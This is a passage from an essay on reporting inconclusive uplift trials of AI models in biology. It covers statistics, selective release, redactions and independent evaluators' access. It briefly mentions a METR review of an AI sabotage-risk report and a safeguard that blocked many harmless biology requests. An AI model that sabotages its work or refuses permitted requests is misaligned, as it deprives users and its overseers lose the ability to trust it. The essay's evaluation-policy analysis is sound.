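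A short statement about an uplift trial can't cover all 30 items. The ones below are those a reader needs to judge an inconclusive result, with Active Site's trial as the example:

| What to state | CONSORT 2025 item | Active Site, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Successes and participants in each arm | 22a, 26 | 4 of 77 with AI, 5 of 76 without |
| Effect with its interval, as a difference and as a ratio | 26 | −1.4 points (−9.9 to 6.9), ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
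| Planned and achieved sample, with the assumptions | 16a, 22a | 150 needed, 160 sought, 153 enrolled, assuming 18.8% and 40.4% would succeed |
| Changes to the protocol | 10 | Pass marks for three tasks, statistical test |
| AI models and dates | 13, 23a, 24a | Models from three developers, 26 June to 22 August 2025, with two added in August |
| Minimum detectable effect | None | About 14 points with 80% power |
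| Effect that matters | None | None in the published paper |

Under CONSORT, researchers should report how they determined the sample size, but they don't have to report how large an effect the trial could detect with the sample it reached. This omission matters because Active Site's sample sizes alone would suggest a well-powered trial.

The statement should include both the difference and the ratio, because readers will otherwise convert one into the other using whatever base rate they have in mind. The models and dates matter more than they would for a drug, because a claim such as "AI did not help novices" is meaningless without a date.

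Hong and colleagues state that their study satisfies CONSORT 2025, and their paper includes nearly everything in the table's last column. However, their abstract omits the interval for the primary endpoint. A checklist ensures that the information appears somewhere in the paper, but most readers see only the headline, so short summaries of the result need their own rules.

### Why observed power adds nothing

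After a non-significant result, researchers sometimes calculate observed power, which is the power their trial had to detect the effect they observed. They reason that if observed power was high and the result was still non-significant, there is probably no effect.

Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, show that this can't work, because observed power is the p-value in another form. For a one-sided z-test at 5%:

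$\text{observed power} = \Phi(z_p - 1.645)$

Here $z_p$ is the number of standard errors by which the observed effect exceeds zero, and $\Phi$ converts a number of standard errors into a probability. Because $z_p$ also determines the p-value, a p-value of 0.05 always gives an observed power of 50%, one of 0.20 gives about 21%, and one of 0.50 gives 5%. With this test, a non-significant result always has an observed power below 50%.

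If two trials are both non-significant, the one with higher observed power has the lower p-value, and therefore more evidence against no effect. This is the reverse of the usual interpretation, in which higher observed power means stronger support for no effect. Hoenig and Heisey call this contradiction the power approach paradox.

The observed power of Active Site's trial was about 2% on the primary endpoint (own calculation), which reflects only that the AI arm did slightly worse. For cell culture it was 53%, which is also the chance, calculated earlier, that a same-size rerun would be significant if the original estimate were exactly right. That figure is a useful forecast for a rerun if the reader accepts that assumption, but it adds no information about the original trial beyond the p-value.

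Unlike observed power, power for a stated hypothetical effect uses an effect size that does not come from the result. Hong and colleagues estimated power for odds ratios of 2 and 3 in this way, and doing so after the trial was harmless. *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) cites earlier warnings against extending criticism of observed power to every power analysis done after the data are in. For the two thresholds, Active Site's trial had about 85% power to detect a 15-point rise and 28% power to detect a 5-point rise (own calculations). Reporting both figures shows readers concerned about a 5-point rise that the trial was unlikely to detect one.

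Hoenig and Heisey would accept this for planning, but they reject the common practice of treating the minimum detectable effect as the largest effect still possible after a non-significant result. Active Site's minimum detectable effect was about 14 points, yet its interval excludes anything above 7. The minimum detectable effect can also be too low a limit. In one of Hoenig and Heisey's examples, the estimate is 2 and the 95% interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01. The test had 97.4% power to detect an effect of 4, so a reader might assume that 4 is ruled out, but it lies inside the interval. A blog post on their paper, *“The Abuse of Power” by J. M. Hoenig and D. M. Heisey* (2024), defends the detectable effect as a decent rough guide to uncertainty, though it agrees that the confidence interval is better. The statement should give the interval to show which effects are compatible with the data,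 and the minimum detectable effect to show what size of effect the trial was designed to detect.

### A model statement

Suppose a developer reruns Active Site's trial with a newer model and gets an inconclusive result. This is how it could report it, with invented numbers:

> Nine of 74 novices with Model X (12.2%) and 5 of 74 with the internet alone (6.8%) completed all core tasks between 4 January and 26 February 2027. The difference was 5.4 percentage points (90% interval −2.7 to 13.8) and the risk ratio was 1.8 (0.7 to 4.3). Before the trial, we set 6.6 points as the smallest uplift that would change our safeguards. The result is inconclusive because it neither shows uplift nor rules out uplift of that size. We planned for 160 participants and enrolled 148, enough to detect a 14-point rise with 80% power. We changed one pass mark before unblinding.

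One journalist could write that AI nearly doubles novices' success, and another could use the same data to write that AI gives no significant uplift. Both headlines would be defensible, so the statement itself should include the verdict. The statement omits "significant" because the interval already contains that information. It also omits "trend", which Active Site used in its summary ("a positive trend"), because the word encourages readers to believe in an effect that the test did not find.

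### How far the data should move a reader

An inconclusive result is still evidence, and a Bayesian summary shows how much. Hoenig and Heisey remark that the argument about power would be moot if people worked out what to believe after seeing the data. But the answer depends on what they believed before, so a team can show the calculation for two readers with quite different prior beliefs.

Let the sceptical reader think that AI probably makes no difference, and be 95% sure that the risk ratio lies between 0.5 and 2. The concerned reader expects AI to double the success rate, and is 95% sure that the ratio lies between 1 and 4. Each of them combines the prior with the trial's result by the weighted average used for pooling trials, as though the prior were one more trial. The table shows the probability each reader gives to AI at least doubling the success rate (own calculations, with a normal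 approximation that is rough for such small counts):

| Reader | Before any trial | After Active Site's result alone | After the invented rerun alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 2.5% | 0.8% | 4% |
| Concerned | 50% | 25% | 46% |

The invented rerun hardly changes either reader's mind. The sceptic becomes slightly more worried because the AI arm did better, and the concerned reader becomes slightly less worried because the AI arm did a little less well than expected. Active Site's original result should move the concerned reader much further, from even odds to one in four, even though its headline was only "no significant difference".

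These priors are fairly strong, each carrying more than twice the weight of the rerun. Wider priors would give the data more weight, and a team should publish its counts so that readers can apply their own priors. The approach also works for comparing trials. *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* examined 43 null results from the 2015 volume of a leading medical journal. The evidence for no effect was strong on average and generally stronger in larger trials, but it varied a great deal, which the phrase "no significant difference" does not show.

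### The finding and the decision

"Inconclusive" describes the data, so it belongs in a separate sentence, and preferably a separate paragraph, from any recommendation about a developer's safeguards. That recommendation also depends on other evidence and on the consequences of being wrong in each direction. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable as an estimate of worst-case risk, which release decisions often need.

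Anthropic made a decision of this kind in May 2025, a month before Active Site's trial began. Its policy at the time required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards for models that could substantially help people with basic technical training to obtain or make such weapons. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic ran trials in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, had experts probe the model, and used several question sets. It could not rule out uplift at the ASL-3 level, so it released the model with ASL-3 safeguards, without claiming to have shown uplift. Participants in Active Site's trial later used the same model, among others. With a threshold of 5 points, that trial's result would still not have ruled out important uplift.

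Uncertainty has not always led to a stricter level. Anthropic kept Claude Opus 4.5 at ASL-3 later that year while preparing for the next level, ASL-4. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.5* describes this as "a non-trivial decision". The company changed its policy in February 2026 and, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the new version puts less weight on ruling capabilities in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. That suits inconclusive evidence better, since it can't rule anything in or out, but an overall assessment is harder for outsiders to check than a threshold.

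Since then, Anthropic has only sometimes separated its findings from its decisions. In September 2026 it wrote of Mythos 5.1 that "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities", which is a finding. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of CB-2, the threshold for helping to develop novel weapons. Later that month it wrote that "we treat Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities", which is a decision and could be right whatever the evidence showed. It explained that Claude Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. It then applied the same expanded biological safeguards as for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. In June, Anthropic had called Claude Sonnet 5's uplift to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons "limited", with a note about uncertainty but no number, so a reader can't tell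 whether "limited" would include a doubling.

### Precaution, and the problem with small trials

The argument for adding safeguards after an inconclusive result is that a missed uplift could contribute to a disaster, while a developer can relax an unnecessary filter. Altman and Bland write that when public health is at stake, we should question whether a lack of evidence justifies inaction. Hoenig and Heisey similarly argue that choosing "no effect" as a test's default puts the burden of proof on whoever suspects harm, and that in public health it is often more important to avoid wrongly concluding that there is no difference.

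Precaution also blocks harmless requests, though. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, because too many were harmless. It continued to block work such as virology and toxicology. In SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), one Anthropic model's score for answering benign biology questions, some of them borderline, rose from about 37% to 57% in early November. These changes also support precaution, because they show that a developer can loosen safeguards after release.

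A more serious objection is that small trials would almost always lead to stricter safeguards. With ten people per arm, a trial of a model that gives no uplift would rule out a 5-point rise only about 1% of the time. With Active Site's sample size, it would do so about a third of the time (own calculations, for a base rate of 6.6%). If every inconclusive result led to stricter safeguards, the developer would know the answer before recruiting anyone, and the trial would be pointless. An 80% chance of ruling out a 5-point rise requires about 305 people per arm, four times as many as in the 2025 trial.

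The opposite rule, that a developer adds safeguards only if a trial shows uplift, is worse because it gives developers a reason to run small trials, which are less likely to detect uplift. Under either rule, whoever sets the sample size has a large influence on the outcome.

A developer can weigh the harm from missing an important uplift, $H$, against the cost of unnecessary safeguards, $C$, instead of reacting to the verdict. It should then add safeguards when the probability of important uplift exceeds $C/(C+H)$. If the harm is 20 times the cost, this threshold is about 4.8%. After the invented rerun, the concerned reader, at 46%, would add safeguards, and the sceptic, at 4%, would narrowly decide against them. Each would have made the same decision before the rerun. Under this rule, a small trial triggers nothing by itself, and the argument moves to the real points of disagreement, which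 are the prior, the harm and the cost.

These numbers are hard to defend in public, so a developer may prefer a simpler commitment. Before the trial, it can write down what it will do under each of the four verdicts and how large the trial must be to count as evidence. If the result is inconclusive, it could keep its existing safeguards or add temporary ones until a set date, by which it must run a larger trial or pool the result with others.

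## What a confidential report can withhold

A developer could publish every figure in the model statement above without helping anyone do the laboratory work. The hazardous parts of a wet-lab trial are mostly the task descriptions, the records of where participants failed, and their conversations with the AI model. A reader needs very little of that material to judge whether a rerun was large enough or whether its data support its conclusion.

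### Sorting the facts

| Fact | What it tells a reader | What it tells an attacker | Publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes and participants in each arm | Base rate, effect and interval | Roughly how hard the tasks are | Yes |
| Planned sample and effect that matters | Whether the trial could answer its question | Almost nothing | Yes |
| Dropout in each arm | Whether the arms stayed comparable | Almost nothing | Yes |
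| Changes after registration | Whether the team moved the pass marks | Little, if the wording is general | Yes, in general terms |
| Generation of the model, safeguards on or off | What the result applies to | Little, though the exact model may be a trade secret | Usually |
| Results for single steps | Where AI helps | Which steps to leave to a model | Case by case |
| Task descriptions and pass marks | Whether the tasks resemble the threat | Possibly a plan of work | No |
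| Failure points and what fixed them | Why the result came out as it did | Which mistakes to avoid | No |
| Transcripts and notebooks | Whether the scoring was right | Answers that the released model refuses to give | No |

A short summary can easily omit dropout, but when few people succeed, dropout can explain the entire result. In the invented rerun, nine people succeeded with AI and five without it. If four people who would have succeeded had left the internet-only arm, and no such people had left the AI arm, AI might have made no difference.

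The last column is for a trial whose tasks are sensitive. Hong and colleagues published much more, including pass marks and how far people got in each task. They used a harmless virus, and their advisory board had weighed the risks. A team that repeats their trial exactly has little reason to disclose less about the tasks than they did, even if the new model is confidential.

### The base rate and the most useful step

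A high success rate without AI is worrying whether or not AI raises it. If 40% of novices could complete a dangerous task with the internet alone, publishing that figure might encourage someone to try. But an attacker who doesn't know what the tasks were learns little from the percentage who completed them, so withholding the tasks makes the numbers much safer to release.

The base rate is also hard to hide, because anyone who has the risk difference and the risk ratio can calculate it by dividing the difference by the ratio minus one. For the model statement, that is 5.4 / (1.8 − 1), or about 6.8%. To hide the base rate, a developer would also have to withhold one of the two measures, and readers could then not tell a near-doubling from a slight proportional increase.

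A result showing which step AI helps with most is harder to classify. Hong and colleagues openly reported that participants in the 2025 trial got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often got wrong answers from the models about cloning. If a similar finding covered a newer model and a more sensitive task, an attacker would learn from it which steps to leave to the model and which ones need a skilled accomplice, but other developers would also learn which questions their filters should catch.

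Those developers are few enough to be told privately, so most people who can act on the finding don't need it to be published. Other readers also lose less than it seems when it is withheld, because the largest gain at any single step of a small trial is probably partly due to chance.

A sensible compromise is to send the finding to developers and officials at once and publish it after they have had time to respond, as security researchers do with software flaws. Researchers should state in the public summary that step results exist and give a date for reconsidering their release. Delay works badly for models whose weights anyone can download, since nobody can add a filter to copies already downloaded. Findings about those models may have to stay private for years.

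### How selective release misleads

Suppose five teams run secret trials of a model that gives no uplift, and each tests at the 5% level. The chance that at least one of them gets a significant result is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If that team alone goes public, everyone hears about a dangerous model and nobody hears about the other four trials. (With Fisher's exact test and Active Site's base rate, each trial's false positive rate is nearer 2%, which brings the chance down to about 10%.)

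A developer that wants to release its model has more reason to publish reassuring results, so its published results will tend to understate the gain from AI. If AI doubles the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, the lowest estimate from five trials of Active Site's size will average a gain of about 1 percentage point. If AI has no effect, the highest of the five will average a gain of 4.7 points (own calculations, normal approximation). Someone who can choose which of five trials to publish can therefore make a model that gives no help appear to help novices more than one that doubles their success rate.

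Withholding only the trials that found significant uplift is a milder filter, but it also distorts the published results. If AI doubles success, the published trials will show an average gain of about 4.2 points instead of 6.6 (own calculation from the power and exaggeration ratio given earlier).

A developer that publishes every trial it finishes can still mislead people by stopping some trials early. Suppose it runs each trial in two equal rounds and drops the trial after the first round whenever the AI arm is ahead. If AI doubles the success rate, the developer will drop nearly four trials in five, and the ones it finishes will show an average gain of about 2 percentage points (own calculation, normal approximation).

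Developers should disclose how many trials they started, finished and stopped, why they stopped each one, and the verdict of each finished trial, including inconclusive ones. Readers can then correct for selective reporting. A p-value of 0.04 is fairly impressive if the developer ran only one trial. But across five trials, a model that provides no uplift would produce at least one p-value of 0.04 or lower 18% of the time (1 − 0.96⁵).

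Even if five companies each ran one trial and reported it honestly to their own governments, the public might hear of only one of the five. Someone outside the companies, perhaps a government institute, has to count the trials. Besides using developers' reports, an institute could ask the ethics and biosafety committees how many trials they had approved.

A developer can register a protocol without publishing it by posting a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the document's text. The code doesn't reveal the text, provided the developer adds some random characters to prevent guessing. If anyone later changes the protocol, the code no longer matches. But the hash proves only that the protocol existed when the hash was posted. A developer could post hashes of five protocols and later reveal only the one it liked, which is another reason to count the hashes.

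Disclosure rules can also discourage testing. According to PulseAugur's summary of a note by METR, an evaluator, METR acknowledges that disclosure might give developers a reason to avoid discovering risks. A rule requiring developers to publish trial counts should therefore also apply to those that ran none, so that they have to report zero.

### What evaluators may publish today

No existing standard quite fits a confidential wet-lab trial. *STREAM (ChemBio)* addresses the problem that many reports give outsiders too little information to confirm an evaluation's quality. It has 28 criteria in six categories, with examples of good reporting. However, its first version concentrates on benchmarks, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares the standard with three model reports from spring 2025.

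The 2026 system cards offer little guidance either, since none of them seems to report a replication. The disclosures above should replace one-word descriptions such as "limited", which Anthropic used for Claude Sonnet 5's uplift.

The closest precedents come from outside biology. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

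METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

A confidential report on an uplift trial could copy that table, but redactions on that scale would be much harder to justify. Anthropic said its aim was to protect information that could speed up its competitors, and a count of how many novices completed a laboratory task would do little to help them.

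Anthropic's current terms are fairly generous to METR, which had six people working inside the company in October. They can publish their conclusions without a veto (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. A confidential trial report should specify which reason applies to each omission, since a reader may accept one and reject the other.

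Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. They include SecureBio, whose expertise most obviously suits a biology trial.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the agreements it signed with four evaluators in November. The evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. This pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

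Some terms of OpenAI's arrangement with the evaluator Apollo Research are worth copying. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact evidence, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable" (Apollo's announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the limits of its own work "meta-transparency".

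The evaluator Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce gives its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board instead. If a wet-lab trial of an unreleased model ran under those terms, even the success counts would stay secret. Transluce will, however, report publicly what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

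These pilots concern alignment and safeguards, so nobody has yet tested their terms on a laboratory trial. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) that there were no standards for how evaluators working inside a company should report their findings.

### Three versions of one report

A developer could publish a short summary, give officials and outside evaluators a fuller version, and give a named independent statistician the complete data file. The statistician would then state publicly whether the summary matches the data.

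The public summary would contain the figures in the model statement, the dropout in each arm and the number of trials. Readers could recalculate the intervals, try their own priors and catch some mistakes. With 74 people in an arm, for example, possible success rates are about 1.35 percentage points apart, and a reported rate of 11.5% must be an error because it falls between two of them. But readers could not tell whether the team had scored the participants correctly.

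The fuller version would add step results, a general description of the tasks and an account of what went wrong. Officials could compare it with what they know about real threats, and evaluators could judge whether the tasks were a reasonable stand-in. METR used a similar process for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, writing a private report for each participating company before the public one. The companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose in the public report, which is a weakness because they were the ones being assessed.

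Companies also decide which officials see the fuller version. After METR's assessment of Anthropic came out, the chair of a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions. In a reply dated 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off. If a developer can refuse a parliamentary committee, its promise to inform "officials" means little unless it names those officials before the trial.

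The complete file would let the statistician recalculate every result from individual records and compare the analysis with the registered plan. Independent reviewers find errors this way. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, it found that a summary of a staff survey had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR agreed with the report that the risk was very low, but not that the evidence presented was adequate to show it. In a wet-lab trial with nine successes, miscounting one participant can change the conclusion.

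A report can mislead even when its numbers are correct. In its public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below a doubling, and Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks were low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Checking the figures alone would not have exposed the problem, so the statistician should also say whether the wording is fair.

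The statistician should also look for omissions that the report doesn't disclose. The February risk report relied heavily on non-public evidence but contained no marked redactions for reviewers to assess. METR did not review whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found the August report moderately reassuring overall, assuming Anthropic was not leaving out the worst information without saying so.

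Marked redactions are easier to handle. METR (2026) saw the unredacted version of a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed, among other things, how much Anthropic had removed and whether the stated reasons were good. In simpler cases, a list of what was removed can be enough. Sato, commenting on METR's evaluation of GPT-5, listed three kinds of material METR had removed, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said none of the redactions had affected the conclusions.

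For the invented rerun, the statistician's statement could be as short as this:

> I received the individual records of all 148 participants and the protocol that the developer deposited in December 2026. I recalculated every figure in the public summary, and all of them match. The developer has registered three trials of this design. It finished two and stopped the other in its third week, when a freezer failed and before anyone had compared the arms. The omitted pages describe tasks and mistakes. Nothing in them changes the verdict, and I think the wording of the summary is fair.

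The statement is reliable only if the file is accurate and complete. Rodriguez and colleagues had to read laboratory notebooks to find the coding error in the 2025 cloning task, so a statistician with only a table of passes and failures would have missed it. Someone with laboratory experience should therefore check a sample of the scores against the notebooks. A dishonest developer could also leave out a whole trial. In 2025, METR warned that its own review practices would not have been robust to a developer that tried to game them.

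The statistician's independence is also hard to secure. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can't be one, because its authority inside the company lasts only as long as Anthropic allows and some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, which METR itself discloses. This doesn't make such reviews worthless, since METR publicly contradicted Anthropic on the points above, but it is a good reason for a contract that prevents the developer from dismissing the statistician before the statement appears. The statement should also identify who chose and paid the statistician. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI has to approve the staff Transluce sends.

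METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, and they discuss it by codename. This leaves fewer colleagues who can notice a mistake, which is probably a harder problem than keeping the file secure.

### Would publishing an inconclusive result help attackers?

An inconclusive result shows that the developer doesn't know whether its model gives novices dangerous help. Someone who learns this might try to misuse the model before the safeguards improve.

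However, the result reveals very little about the model itself. The hypothetical rerun moved the concerned reader's probability of a doubling from 50% to 46%, and an attacker who started with the same beliefs would learn no more than that. The developer can reduce the remaining risk by deciding on its safeguards before publishing.

Silence can reveal the same information. Active Site advertises for participants, so outsiders know roughly when its rounds start and finish. If a developer always announces reassuring results and visibly tightens its safeguards after alarming ones, people will infer from silence that the result was inconclusive. The objection is much stronger for details. Saying that the trial was inconclusive about whether the filters block help with a particular step would show an attacker where to look, so that detail belongs in the fuller version.

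If an inconclusive result is unpublished, each side can claim it as support. If the hypothetical rerun were secret, an executive could cite it as showing no significant uplift and a briefed official could cite it as showing a near-doubling, and nobody else could check how little either claim proves. Publication won't stop people from quoting the result selectively, but it lets anyone respond by pointing to the confidence interval.

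Everyone who receives the fuller version could agree to say nothing about the result beyond the published verdict. Such an agreement might silence an official who thinks the summary is misleading, so it should include a way for officials to complain. Transluce, for example, can take disputes about redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee.

If a developer refuses to publish even the counts, outsiders should give its claim almost no weight. "No significant uplift in a confidential trial" could describe a trial with 300 people per arm or one with ten, and the smaller trial would probably miss even a tripling.
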